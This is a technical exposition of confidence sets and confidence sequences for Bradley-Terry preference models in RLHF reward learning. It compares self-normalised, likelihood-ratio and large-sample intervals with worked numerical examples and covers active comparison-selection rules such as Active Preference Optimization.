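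| Random, maximum likelihood | 69.5% ± 0.5 | 4,876 s |
| Active, maximum likelihood | 69.8% ± 0.4 | 4,982 s |
| Random, mirror descent | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 1,456 s |
| Active, mirror descent | 70.4% ± 0.3 | 1,489 s |

The threefold gain in speed is clear, but the differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, and with random selection mirror descent did slightly worse than maximum likelihood. In a separate test on 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons, mirror descent learned faster than maximum likelihood fitted by stochastic gradient descent, but the gap shrank when both methods used the Adam optimiser. Li and colleagues suggest that Adam already exploits some of the curvature, so part of the original advantage probably came from better optimisation rather than a better estimator.

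The code also differs from the algorithm in the proof. It skips the projection and approximates the inverse matrix with three steps of the conjugate gradient method. The experiments therefore support the update as a fast way to train, but they don't test whether the confidence set contains θ*.

They do provide a rare measurement of κ, which averaged 172 during training, with a spread of 85. This average corresponds to a largest logit of about 5.1, or a winning probability of 99.4%, and makes √κ about 13. These figures describe the fitted model's predictions, which may be more extreme than the true preferences.

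### Newer Bernstein inequalities

A tighter noise bound gives a smaller confidence set, since γ is the noise bound plus √λ S. Several recent papers look for noise bounds with better constants or a weaker dependence on the number of features.

*A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (Ziemann, 2024) replaces the truncated normal distribution with uniform distributions over ellipsoids. Their overlap has a simple formula, so the proof avoids the difficult integral over a ball. With enough data, the bound has the same form as the 2011 theorem, with the largest variance of any noise term in place of R² and an extra factor of 1/(1 − ε), where ε is a small number chosen by the analyst.

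For preference data, this theorem gives no improvement if even one comparison is between equally preferred options, because the largest variance is then 1/4, which equals R². But the proof replaces each comparison's variance with the largest one earlier than necessary. If each comparison keeps its own variance, the same steps work with H* in place of V and give a bound in the norm that the local confidence set uses.

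That version needs a minimum curvature in every direction. The original theorem's printed condition is proportional to (d + 2)/ε, but the proof requires (d + 2)/ε². With ten features, ε = 1/2 and Ziemann's other tuning constant also at 1/2, the requirement is 108, equivalent to 432 evenly matched comparisons in each direction. A regulariser can supply this curvature instead, but this increases √λ S.

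The authors of *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* avoid mixtures for their basic inequality. They follow the hyperbolic cosine of the length of the normalised noise sum, which behaves like a one-dimensional process. For a sample size n fixed in advance, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

‖S_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ B log(2/δ) + C √(2 log(2/δ)) for all t ≤ n.

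For yes-or-no answers, B can be 1/3. The sum of Var(η)‖z‖²_{V⁻¹} over the comparisons is at most C², where V includes the current z. Each comparison therefore contributes its own variance to the radius, even though the norm uses the unweighted matrix V.

In the running example, with 1,000 comparisons spread evenly over ten directions and the identity as regulariser, this bound is 10 if every comparison is evenly matched, while the 2011 theorem gives 3.6. The two bounds are about equal if every comparison has a logit of 4, and the newer one is smaller if the comparisons are more lopsided. The newer bound helps only if the variances are known in advance to be small. The paper has a version that estimates the variance from the data, but it assumes that the variance is the same in every round, which is false for Bradley-Terry answers whenever the logits differ.

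The inequality of Akhavan and colleagues addresses the number of features. The bound of Faury and colleagues contains d log 2, which counts every feature even if the comparisons never vary it. Akhavan and colleagues separate the directions that the data have covered substantially from the rest. They apply the truncated-mixture bound to the covered directions and a sub-Gaussian bound to the remainder. The result depends on I = ½ log det(I_d + Σ z zᵀ/λ), where I_d is the identity matrix, and not directly on d. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−y), for λ ≥ 1 and all t,

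‖S_t‖_{H*⁻¹} ≤ √λ + (78 I + 4y)/√λ + √(18 I + 6y).

With the same 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the dimension-free bound is about 31 at the best λ, whether there are ten features or 4,096 features with only ten directions appearing in the data. The older bound, also at its best λ, is 6.9 for ten features but about 107 for 4,096. Because of its constants, the dimension-free bound is a poor choice for small problems, but it is much better for the last layer of a language model if the comparisons vary mainly along a few directions.

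Akhavan and colleagues also remove the need to fix T before choosing λ by applying their bound to a grid of regularisers at once. This adds only a log log t term, although the stated constant rises to 100. They note that a concurrent inequality by Metelli and colleagues replaces Σ z zᵀ in the determinant with its variance-weighted version. This reduces the radius further when most comparisons are lopsided, because directions with little variance then add little to it.

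## Confidence sets defined by a drop in likelihood

Every set so far starts from a bound on the noise and converts it into a bound on the weights. The conversion costs a factor of κ, or of 1 + 2S, because the slope of the sigmoid can differ between θ* and the estimate. A second construction avoids the conversion by keeping every parameter that explains the answers nearly as well as the best one does:

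C = { θ of length at most S : L(θ) − L(θ̂) ≤ b }.

Here L is the unpenalised log-loss, θ̂ minimises it over vectors of length at most S, and b is a threshold. The log-loss is the negative log-likelihood, so θ belongs to C if the observed answers are at most e^b times as probable under θ̂ as under θ.

### The shape of the set

The log-loss is convex, so the parameters whose loss stays below a given level form a convex set, and intersecting it with the ball of radius S keeps it convex. A standard solver can therefore find the largest preference difference z·θ over θ in C, which was hard for some of the sets based on H(θ). Checking whether a given θ belongs to C only requires computing its loss, without building or inverting a matrix. If the solver stops early when fitting θ̂, at a parameter with a slightly higher loss, the resulting set is larger than C and still has the stated coverage, whereas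 an ellipsoid centred on that parameter is not guaranteed to keep its coverage.

Suppose there is one feature with S = 4, and the first option wins 88 of 100 comparisons with z = 1. The estimate is 1.99. For δ = 0.05, the theorem below gives b = 10.7, so C runs from 0.77 to 3.75. Like the sets based on H(θ), C extends further above the estimate than below. A parabola with the same curvature at the estimate would give 0.57 to 3.41.

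If the first option wins all 100 comparisons, C runs from 2.0 to 4. With S = 6, it would run from 2.1 to 6. In both cases, the upper end is just the length limit S.

### Why the true parameter stays in the set

Fix a parameter ν before the experiment and follow the likelihood ratio

R_t(ν) = exp( L(θ*) − L(ν) ),

which is the probability of the answers under ν divided by their probability under θ*. If the first option wins, the ratio is multiplied by σ(z·ν)/σ(z·θ*), and this happens with probability σ(z·θ*). Otherwise the factor is (1 − σ(z·ν))/(1 − σ(z·θ*)). The mean factor is therefore

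σ(z·ν) + 1 − σ(z·ν) = 1.

R_t(ν) is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, whatever rule the learner uses to choose z from past answers.

This is again a gambler's fortune. Writing ν = θ* + u gives

log R_t = u·S_t − Σ log E[exp(η z·u)],

with each expectation taken given the past. The deduction for each comparison is exactly what makes the game fair. The 2011 theorem deducts more than necessary, and the variance-based deduction of Faury and colleagues is only large enough for small bets. For a bet of size 3 on an option that wins 1% of the time, the 2011 deduction is 1.125, the variance-based one is 0.089, and the exact one is 0.145. Since the exact deduction works for bets of any size, the proof doesn't need to confine u to the unit ball.

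Setting ν = θ̂ would turn log R_t into L(θ*) − L(θ̂), the quantity we want to bound. But θ̂ depends on the answers, so the ratio is then no longer a supermartingale, as Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*. For example, after a single comparison with z = 1, the constrained estimate is S or −S, depending on which option won, and the ratio has mean 2σ(S), which is 1.96 for S = 4.

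Lee and colleagues instead average R_t(ν) over a prior distribution Q, as in the method of mixtures. The average is still a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every round,

L(θ*) ≤ log(1/δ) − log ∫ exp(−L(ν)) dQ(ν).

The remaining task is to bound the integral from below. Let Q be uniform on the ball of radius S, and shrink the ball towards θ̂ by a factor c between 0 and 1. The smaller ball consists of the points (1 − c)θ̂ + cν, with ν in the original ball. It lies inside the original, occupies a fraction c^d of its volume, and contains no point further than 2Sc from θ̂. If ρ is the steepest slope of the log-loss anywhere in the original ball, the loss on the smaller one is at most L(θ̂) + 2Scρ. The integral is therefore at least c^d exp(−L(θ̂) − 2Scρ), and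 so

L(θ*) − L(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2Sρc.

This holds for every c at once, so the learner can pick the best one after seeing the data. It is c = d/(2Sρ), or 1 if that is larger than 1, and the threshold becomes

b = log(1/δ) + d log( max(e, 2eSρ/d) ).

Lee and colleagues derive the same threshold from a PAC-Bayesian inequality, which bounds an average over a prior by an average over a distribution that may depend on the data. They make both distributions uniform, which they describe as an unpopular choice for confidence sequences.

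### The terms of the threshold

If θ* only had to be compared with one alternative named in advance, the threshold would be just log(1/δ), which is 3.0 for δ = 0.05. The second term is needed because θ* is compared with the best parameter in hindsight. The loss can't vary by more than 2Sρ across the ball, so the logarithm measures roughly how finely parameters can be distinguished from the answers in one direction, and there are d directions. The maximum with e only matters when there are few comparisons relative to the number of features.

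For yes-or-no answers, a prediction error σ(z·θ) − y can't exceed 1 in size, so ρ is at most the number of comparisons, which is t − 1 at round t. Lee and colleagues give a looser bound, (1 + S/2)(t − 1), because they bound each prediction error by the noise, which is at most 1, plus the gap between two predicted probabilities, which is at most S/2. With ten features, S = 4, 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the tighter bound lowers b from 91 to 80.

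A cautious choice of S increases b only slightly, because S appears only inside the logarithm. In this example, raising S from 2 to 6 increases b from 73 to 84 but multiplies κ by 43. b depends much more on the number of features. With 4,096 features, S = 4 and 1,000 comparisons, b is about 6,800. The log-loss of a parameter in the ball can't exceed 4,018 on that many comparisons, so C is the whole ball.

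Some of this extra width comes from the shrunken-ball argument rather than the likelihood ratio. In the one-feature example, computing the integral numerically reduces the threshold from 10.7 to 5.3 and narrows the set from 0.77–3.75 to 1.09–3.15. With the exact integral, the set contains every θ whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density, a description that Kirschner and colleagues credit to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020). A Bayesian who has computed a posterior can therefore report a valid confidence sequence even if the prior is badly chosen, as long as the prior doesn't exclude θ* and was fixed before the data arrived. The set generally doesn't contain 1 − δ of the posterior probability, so it is not a credible set.

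The integral is hard to compute when there are many features. Kirschner and colleagues show that variational inference, a standard method for approximating posteriors, gives a lower bound on the integral's logarithm. Using that bound can only raise the threshold, so the set keeps its coverage, but a poor approximation makes the set larger.

### An ellipsoid that contains the set

Finding the worst case over C takes a separate optimisation for each pair. An ellipsoid replaces this with the formula β‖z‖_{A⁻¹}, where A is its matrix, which matters when a learner has thousands of candidate pairs. Lee and colleagues prove that C lies inside the ellipsoid

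‖θ − θ̂‖²_{H(θ̂)} ≤ 2(1 + S)(4S²λ + b).

The proof expands the loss around θ̂. The linear term is at least zero because θ̂ is a constrained minimum. The remainder is a weighted sum of (z·(θ − θ̂))², where each weight averages the sigmoid's slope between the logits z·θ̂ and z·θ, with more weight near z·θ̂. By self-concordance, each weight is at least σ′(z·θ̂)/(2 + 2S). The sum is at most b, so ‖θ − θ̂‖² is at most 2(1 + S)b in the norm of H(θ̂) without its regulariser.

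The term 4S²λ accounts for adding λI to the matrix, since two vectors in the ball are at most 2S apart. It doesn't need the factor 2(1 + S), because λI doesn't depend on the sigmoid's slope. The estimate has no penalty, so λ only has to make the matrix invertible and can be tiny.

The factor 1 + S reintroduces some of the dependence on S that the threshold doesn't have. If the loss were a parabola, the squared radius would be 2b. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons in the ten-feature example cover ten perpendicular directions equally and each option wins half the time. With b = 80, the half-width of C in one of those directions is 2.9, but the ellipsoid's is 5.7, which exceeds the length limit of 4. Like the factor 1 + 2S in the previous section, 2(1 + S) is larger than the sigmoid requires. For logits between −4 and 4, it equals 10, but a factor of 3.5 is enough and reduces the ellipsoid's half-width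 to 3.3.

### Thresholds from online prediction

The averaged likelihood ratio can also be understood as a forecasting record. Imagine a forecaster who sees each question z, announces a probability for the answer, and pays minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. The forecaster's regret is their total payment minus L(θ̂), which is what the best single parameter would have paid. Then

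L(θ*) − L(θ̂) = regret + ( L(θ*) − total payment ).

The exponential of the bracket is the product of the forecast probabilities divided by the product of the true ones. This ratio is a martingale for the same reason as R_t(ν), so with probability at least 1 − δ the bracket never reaches log(1/δ). Someone who predicts each answer before seeing it is therefore unlikely to do much better than someone who knows θ*. If the regret is at most B_t after t rounds, then B_t + log(1/δ) is a valid threshold.

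The proof with the uniform prior is a special case. A forecaster who starts with the prior Q, updates it by Bayes' rule and predicts with the average probability has a total log loss of exactly −log ∫ exp(−L(ν)) dQ(ν). The shrunken ball gives a bound on this forecaster's regret.

Nobody has to run the forecaster, because the threshold only requires a proof that one with low regret exists. This is useful because some of the best regret bounds for logistic regression belong to algorithms that are too slow to use. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*, an earlier paper than their unified confidence sequence, took such a bound from Foster and colleagues (2018) and obtained

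b = 10d log(e + St/(2d)) + 2(S + e − 2) log(1/δ).

Their theorem prints 4d where this formula has 2d, but the regret bound that it relies on has 2d.

The factor S in front of log(1/δ) comes from splitting the bracket into two parts. One is a sum of noise terms, each up to 2S in size, and the other is minus the total Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities. The paper bounds the noise with Freedman's inequality, which weakens as the largest possible noise term grows, and uses the divergence to cancel the variance. Splitting the bracket loses information, because the exponential of the whole bracket already has mean 1. Kirschner and colleagues instead apply Ville's inequality to the whole bracket, which reduces the second term to log(1/δ).

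In the ten-feature example, this change lowers the threshold only from about 560 to 534, because most of the threshold comes from the constant 10 in the regret bound. The uniform-prior threshold of 80 is a much larger improvement.

*Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) sets the threshold using the actual log loss of a forecaster that predicts each answer from an estimate based on earlier answers. The threshold then has no explicit term for the number of features, but it depends on how good the predictions were, and bad early ones can make it much larger. With one feature and S = 4, the constrained estimate after a single win gives the same option a 98.2% chance of winning again. If it loses, the log loss is 4.0, which is more than the log(1/δ) term. The paper therefore studies how to choose the estimates, and connects the problem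 to online algorithms that regularise each fit.

### A Gaussian prior and a smaller threshold

Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, replace the uniform prior with a normal one that has mean zero and standard deviation γ in every direction. For Bradley-Terry answers their threshold is

b = ‖θ̂‖²/(2γ²) + ½ log det( I + (γ²/4) Σ z zᵀ ) + log(1/δ).

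The 1/4 is the sigmoid's largest slope. Because the loss's curvature never exceeds this, a Gaussian integral bounds the average likelihood from below. Clerico and colleagues centre the set on the estimate with penalty ‖θ‖²/(2γ²), but their regret bound holds for any reference parameter, so the norm-constrained θ̂ can also be the centre. With γ = S, the first term is at most 1/2.

With ten features, S = 4 and 1,000 comparisons, the threshold is at most 33.5, compared with 80 for the uniform prior. The uniform-prior proof assumes that the loss rises at its steepest rate in every direction away from θ̂, so it needs a ball whose radius shrinks like 1/t. Near a minimum the loss is close to a parabola, so a radius that shrinks like 1/√t is small enough, which halves the coefficient of log t from d to d/2. Clerico and colleagues describe the earlier threshold as equal to the worst case of their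 own, which understates their improvement. They also note that, under regularity conditions, the best possible worst-case regret grows like (d/2) log t, so this method can't reduce the leading term further.

The determinant depends on the questions asked, and directions absent from the data don't affect it. With 4,096 features but only ten directions in the comparisons, the threshold is at most 33.5, while the uniform-prior set is the whole ball. The formula also doesn't require a known bound on the length of θ*. A badly chosen γ makes the set larger, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

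If the questions don't depend on the answers and the sample size is fixed in advance, Clerico and colleagues can remove log t altogether. They use a forecaster who knows every question beforehand and also knows θ*. This is legitimate because the forecaster exists only in the proof. The resulting threshold is

d log(1 + κ/2) + 2 log(1/δ),

and it applies to L(θ) − L(θ̂) when θ̂ is in the interior of the allowed set. For ten features and S = 4 it is 39.8, whatever the sample size. That is more than the 33.5 for adaptive questions at 1,000 comparisons, and it becomes the smaller of the two only after about 3,500.

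### When the two constructions agree

Suppose each answer were a number equal to z·θ* plus normal noise with standard deviation R. The log-loss would then be a parabola in every direction, and with an unconstrained estimate

L(θ) − L(θ̂) = (1/(2R²)) Σ (z·(θ − θ̂))².

A likelihood drop of b then defines an ellipsoid with radius R√(2b) in the norm of Σ z zᵀ. The proofs also match, since the likelihood ratio for θ* + R²u equals the fortune M_t(u) that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use. With a normal prior, Kirschner and colleagues obtain an ellipsoid with the same centre and matrix as the 2011 one. Its squared radius can be as little as half the older one because their proof avoids the triangle inequality.

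With yes-or-no answers, the loss is no longer quadratic, and the constructions give different sets. The self-normalised ellipsoid needs the factor κ, while the likelihood set evaluates the loss at each candidate θ and so uses the sigmoid's actual shape between θ̂ and θ.

As the data grow, the likelihood set gets closer to an ellipsoid whose matrix is H(θ̂), not V/κ. If the first option in the one-feature example wins 8,800 of 10,000 comparisons, the uniform-prior set extends 0.174 above the estimate and 0.167 below it, while the parabola gives 0.170 on both sides.

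## How wide the guaranteed intervals are

The constructions so far have explicit constants, so we can compare them on the same data. Suppose a learner with ten features makes 1,000 comparisons, 100 along each of ten perpendicular unit vectors, and sets δ = 0.05. V is then a multiple of the identity, so an ellipsoid built from V gives every unit vector z the same interval width.

### Two ellipsoids at three length limits

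The table compares the κ-based ellipsoid with the ellipsoid that Lee and colleagues put around their likelihood set. Both use κλ = 1, which makes V equal to 101 times the identity. The likelihood ellipsoid is defined in the norm of H(θ̂), and multiplying its radius by √κ gives the worst-case radius in the norm of V. Each half-width is the radius in the norm of V divided by √101.

| S | Half-width without data | κ-based radius | κ-based half-width | Likelihood radius, converted | Likelihood half-width, converted |
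|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 3.6 | 65 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 208 | 21 | 214 | 21 |
| 6 | 6 | 1,470 | 146 | 692 | 69 |

The likelihood figures use the previous section's tighter bound on the steepness of the log-loss. The published constant gives radii of 68, 228 and 746. Either way, the likelihood ellipsoid is smaller only at S = 6.

Even without data, the length limit keeps every preference difference between −S and S. Every half-width in the table is larger than S, so if the estimated preference difference is near zero, neither ellipsoid narrows this range after 1,000 comparisons. If the estimate is at the edge of the range, its error could be as large as 2S, or 4 when S = 2, so a bound of 3.6 is a slight improvement. Raising the regularisation parameter λ doesn't help much, because it narrows the κ-based interval for S = 2 only towards a half-width of 2, which the length limit already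 gives.

The conversion by √κ is too loose here because it treats every comparison as if its logit were S. The squared logits of ten perpendicular pairs sum to at most S², so with S = 6 the root mean square logit is at most 1.9. A learner can avoid the conversion by computing H(θ̂). If all ten pairs are close to even, the half-widths of the likelihood ellipsoid are then 4.2, 5.7 and 6.9 for the three values of S. These are much smaller than the half-widths of the κ-based ellipsoid at S = 4 and S = 6, but still larger than the half-widths without data.

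### A pair with 72 wins out of 100

Now let S = 2, and suppose that the first option wins 72 of the 100 comparisons along one direction, while the other nine directions split evenly. The estimated preference difference is log(72/28) = 0.94. The sigmoid's slope at that value is 0.2, so the standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.2) ≈ 0.22. The next table gives several 95% intervals for this pair, each cut off at the length limit.

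| Interval | Pairs covered at once | Valid at every round and with adaptive questions | Preference difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample, ±1.96 standard errors | this one | no | 0.51 to 1.38 |
| Large-sample likelihood set | all | no | 0.04 to 1.98 |
| Likelihood interval from this pair's answers | this one | yes | 0.24 to 1.73 |
| The same, with δ divided by ten | the ten compared pairs | yes | 0.11 to 1.89 |
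| Likelihood set, normal prior | all | yes | −0.56 to 2 |
| Likelihood set, uniform prior | all | yes | −1.57 to 2 |
| κ-based ellipsoid | all | yes | −2 to 2 |

The last three intervals don't determine which option is better, even though one option won 72% of the time. If we approximate the log-loss by a parabola, the uniform-prior set has a half-width of 2.7, or 2.8 with the published constant. The large-sample interval has a half-width of 0.44.

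The third and fourth rows show that a guaranteed interval doesn't have to be this wide. Because the directions are perpendicular, this pair's logit doesn't affect the answers about the other nine pairs. The likelihood-ratio martingale for this logit therefore involves only the pair's own 100 answers, and the normal-prior threshold with one feature is 5.4. Dividing δ among the ten pairs raises the threshold to 7.7, and the interval still excludes zero. Both intervals remain valid if the learner stops early or chooses questions adaptively.

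This method only works if the learner compares the same pair many times. Preference datasets for language models usually contain one answer per pair, so the learner has to combine answers about different pairs through the shared weights.

### Where the extra width comes from

At S = 2, the κ-based half-width of 3.6 is about eight times the large-sample one. Most of this gap is the product of three factors:

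- Covering every direction at once multiplies the width by 2.2. For normal errors in ten dimensions, a 95% ellipsoid has a radius of 4.3 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for one direction.
- Covering every round and allowing adaptive questions multiplies it by another 1.7, which brings the radius to 7.2 standard errors.
- The mismatch between noise and slope in the κ-based proof multiplies it by another 2.1.

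The regulariser adds the remaining 0.2. The third factor is entirely slack in the bound, and it rises to 13 at S = 4 and 91 at S = 6.

The first factor is unavoidable if the intervals must cover every possible z, but that is rarely necessary. With ten features, the radius is 4.3 standard errors, the same as dividing δ among about 2,700 pairs under the normal approximation. With 4,096 features, covering every direction requires a radius of about 65 standard errors, while covering a million named pairs requires 5.5. For language models, it is therefore much better to guarantee intervals for a list of pairs than for every direction.

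For a single pair, making the interval hold at every round widens it by only about a fifth. A University of Washington course exercise calls the result a "slightly inflated bound."

Adaptive questions can widen the intervals much more when the learner has to combine answers about different pairs. Lattimore showed that in linear regression, some rules for choosing questions make an error of order √(d log t) standard errors unavoidable, even in one direction. Intervals guaranteed for every rule must be wide enough to allow for errors of this size, even if the learner's actual rule doesn't cause them.

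Better tuning would remove part of the 1.7. The normal prior in the table has a standard deviation of 2 in each of ten directions, so a typical draw has length 6.3, although θ* has length at most 2. A standard deviation of S/√d ≈ 0.63 matches this limit better. It lowers the threshold from 26.2 to 16.1 and the radius from 7.2 to 5.7 standard errors, which moves the lower end of the interval from −0.56 to −0.24. The learner has to choose the prior before seeing the answers, but this choice requires only S and d.

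The uniform-prior threshold is 73, and most of the difference between 73 and 16 is also slack. All these sets have the same guarantee, so the normal-prior set with the smaller standard deviation is the best here.

### A narrower interval for one direction

In 2021, Jun, Jain and colleagues, in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, proved an interval for a single direction whose width has no factor of √d or κ. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, state it as follows. For a z fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

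|z·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 2.4 ‖z‖_{H*⁻¹} √log(2(2 + m)/δ).

Here θ̂ is the plain maximum likelihood estimate, H* is the curvature matrix at θ* without a regulariser, and m is the number of distinct comparisons z in the data. The norm ‖z‖_{H*⁻¹} is the large-sample standard error. The half-width is 6.0 standard errors when m = 10 and 7.8 when m = 1,000, regardless of the number of features. Since H* is unknown, a learner has to use H(θ̂), which can widen the interval by a further factor of 1.5.

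The proof starts from the exact equation θ̂ − θ* = G⁻¹S, where S here is the noise sum and G averages the slopes between θ* and θ̂. Replacing G by H* gives the main part of the error,

z·H*⁻¹S = Σ (z·H*⁻¹z_i) η_i.

If the questions don't depend on the answers, the weights on the noise terms are fixed. The weighted sum is then a one-dimensional sum of independent terms with total variance ‖z‖²_{H*⁻¹}, and Bernstein's inequality gives a bound that doesn't depend on d. The rest of the error comes from the difference between G and H*, and is small only if every compared logit has already been estimated fairly accurately.

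Two conditions follow from this argument. First, the questions must form a fixed design, because otherwise the weights would depend on the noise. In Zhao and Jun's method, the learner chooses questions adaptively, then asks the whole list again and fits the final estimate only to the new answers. This restores the guarantee but doubles the number of answers needed. Zhao and Jun also mistakenly say that the 2011 bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues needs non-adaptive data.

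Second, the data must cover every compared direction well. Each z in the data must satisfy

‖z‖²_{H*⁻¹} ≤ 1/γ, with γ = 64 (d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ)).

The example meets the first condition if the learner fixed the 1,000 comparisons in advance, but it fails the second. In the direction with 72 wins, 1/‖z‖² is about 20, while γ is about 1,500. The learner would need 75 times as much data, or about 75,000 comparisons if every direction had a slope of 0.2. With that much data the half-width would be 0.15, so the theorem isn't useful to a learner who only needs an accuracy of 0.5.

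No choice of comparisons avoids this requirement. The sum of σ′(z·θ*)‖z‖²_{H*⁻¹} over the comparisons is always d, and σ′ never exceeds 1/4. At least one compared z therefore has ‖z‖²_{H*⁻¹} of 4d/n or more, so n must be at least 4dγ. This minimum is 60,000 comparisons for ten features and 7.7 billion for 4,096 features.

Mason, Jun and Jain, in *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits*, give a milder condition, under which γ is about 270 in the example. The data still fall short of it by a factor of 13. They suspect that maximum likelihood can't avoid some condition of this kind, because the estimate is biased and the interval is accurate only once the squared bias is small compared with the variance.

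But bias is a minor problem in this example. If the true winning probability is 72%, the estimated logit is too large by about 0.011 on average, which is 5% of a standard error. Even for a pair with a logit of 2, the bias is only about 12% of a standard error. Mason and colleagues note that the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, which adds half a win and half a loss to the record, is much less biased in one dimension. Here it lowers the estimate by 0.011, removing almost all the bias. Most of the 75-fold shortfall therefore looks like slack in the proof.

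### Large-sample intervals

Statisticians usually get a confidence interval for a preference difference from the normal approximation. Liu and colleagues review this approach. Under suitable conditions, √n(θ̂ − θ*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero, and the learner estimates its covariance by substituting θ̂ for θ*. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, this gives the Wald interval

z·θ̂ ± 1.96 ‖z‖_{H(θ̂)⁻¹},

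with no regulariser in H. The interval applies to any reward contrast whose direction the data cover.

For the pair with 72 wins, the Wald interval is 0.94 ± 0.44, about a third as wide as the 2021 theorem's interval would be if the theorem's conditions held. The Wald interval's coverage should be close to 95% here because the design is balanced and fixed, and each direction has 100 answers. But this coverage is approximate, with an error that depends on the unknown θ*, and the theory behind it requires many comparisons per feature.

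Some realistic datasets do not meet this requirement. Li and colleagues trained a reward model with 4,096 features on 6,400 comparisons. That is fewer than two comparisons per feature, so if the z's are in general position, some weight vector will almost certainly predict every answer correctly, even if the answers are coin flips. The unpenalised log-loss then has no finite minimiser, so there is no estimate on which to centre a Wald interval. A penalty makes the estimate finite but adds bias that the Wald formula does not account for.

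Liu and colleagues also point out that classical ranking problems compare a fixed list of items with fixed scores, whereas in RLHF the model keeps generating new responses, and the comparisons depend on the prompts, the model's policy and the annotators. They describe valid inference under adaptive collection and differences between annotators as largely open. The confidence sequences in the table handle adaptive collection when the Bradley-Terry model holds, so the open problem in that case is to make valid intervals about as narrow as Wald's.

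### Why practitioners tune β

With the proven β, intervals often include every value that the length limit allows. A learner that uses them to decide when to stop would keep requesting comparisons long after the answer was clear. Practitioners therefore often keep the norm and choose β by experiment. Some methods don't need β. Zhao and Jun implement the method of Das and colleagues as a rule that asks about the pair with the widest interval, and multiplying every width by the same β doesn't change which interval is widest.

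Their own simulations show how a proven interval turns into a tuned one. They use 15 features and 100 pairs, and count a pair as "certified" after t answers if |z·θ̂| exceeds

√log(200(2 + t)/δ) · ‖z‖,

where the norm comes from the inverse of a regularised H(θ̂). This formula drops the constant 2.4, and the simulations use adaptively collected answers. They also stop at 20,000 answers, whereas the coverage condition would require at least 118,000 for any δ that the theorem allows. With δ = 0.05, the multiplier at 20,000 answers is 4.3. Under the normal approximation, covering 100 pairs at once takes 3.5. The certified signs may therefore be about as reliable as intended, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

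A tuned β usually has no finite-sample guarantee. One can try to recover one by solving for the δ that gives the chosen threshold. In the example, the normal-prior threshold is 23.2 plus log(1/δ) before adjusting the prior. Any threshold below 23.2, such as the large-sample threshold of 9.2 for all pairs, therefore corresponds to a failure probability above 1, which gives no guarantee.

For a fixed design and a large sample, the normal approximation can be used to estimate the coverage that a tuned β gives. With ten features, an ellipsoid with β = 2 in the norm of H(θ̂) gives an interval for any one pair that contains the true value about 95% of the time. The ellipsoid contains θ* only about 5% of the time, so the intervals for all pairs are rarely all correct at once.

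A learner can also test a tuned β by simulation. They pick a plausible θ, generate answers from the Bradley-Terry model, run the actual rule for choosing questions and stopping, and record how often the intervals contain the true preference differences. Repeating this for several values of θ can reveal a β that is much too small. But good coverage in simulation is evidence only for the parameters and rule tested, whereas the theorems cover every θ* of length at most S.

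## Choosing the next comparison by interval width

Interval widths can guide the choice of the next comparison even when β is so large that the intervals don't show which item in any pair has the higher reward. The half-width for a pair with feature difference z is β‖z‖_{V⁻¹}, and β is the same for every pair. The pair with the largest ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} therefore has the widest interval whatever β is, and a width-based rule selects that pair next.

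In the earlier two-feature example, V = diag(91, 11). The norm is 0.302 for (0, 1), 0.226 for the two diagonal pairs and 0.105 for (1, 0). The learner asks its next 80 questions about (0, 1), which brings both diagonal entries of V to 91 and also lowers the norm of the diagonal pairs to 0.105. If the learner had asked those 80 questions about (1, 0) instead, the norm of the diagonal pairs would have dropped only to 0.220.

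The benefit of repeating a question shrinks quickly. If z has squared norm q before a comparison, it has squared norm q/(1 + q) afterwards. A comparison with q = 1 halves the squared norm, while one with q = 0.01 lowers it by about 1%.

### Two earlier rules

In 2021, Saha proposed Maximum-Informative-Pair, a width-based rule for dueling bandits, where a random set of options arrives each round and the learner has to show good ones while still learning. The learner first discards any option whose advantage over some rival has an interval entirely below zero. It then compares the pair with the widest interval among the remaining options. If the intervals contain the true values, the best option is never discarded, and neither option shown can be much worse than it unless the intervals are wide. The total loss over T rounds grows like d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

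*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner choose the prompt as well. The learner estimates each response's Borda value, the probability that it beats a randomly drawn response. It picks the prompt whose best Borda value is most uncertain, takes the response with the highest upper bound, and compares it with a random one. Because the second response is random, each answer is an unbiased observation of the Borda value, so ordinary kernel regression can estimate it. With a linear kernel, the loss on the worst prompt falls like d log T/√T.

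Das and colleagues object that a random response will usually lose, so comparing against it provides little information. They also point out that the theory assumes rewards and Borda values lie in the same function space. This assumption generally fails for linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, because a Borda value is an average of sigmoids. Mehta and colleagues drop the random opponent for language models, since a random string of tokens is obviously bad.

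### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues first posted Active Preference Optimization (APO) in 2024. The learner has a pool of prompts with several responses to each, and a budget of T comparisons. In each round, the learner:

1. fits θ̂ by minimising the log-loss over the allowed parameters;
2. computes the curvature matrix H(θ̂);
3. searches every prompt and every pair of responses to it for the z with the largest norm under H(θ̂)⁻¹;
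4. asks an annotator to compare that pair.

After T rounds, the learner averages all the estimates. The final policy picks the response with the highest reward under this average. Das and colleagues measure the policy's loss as the gap in true reward between the best response and the chosen one, on the prompt where this gap is largest.

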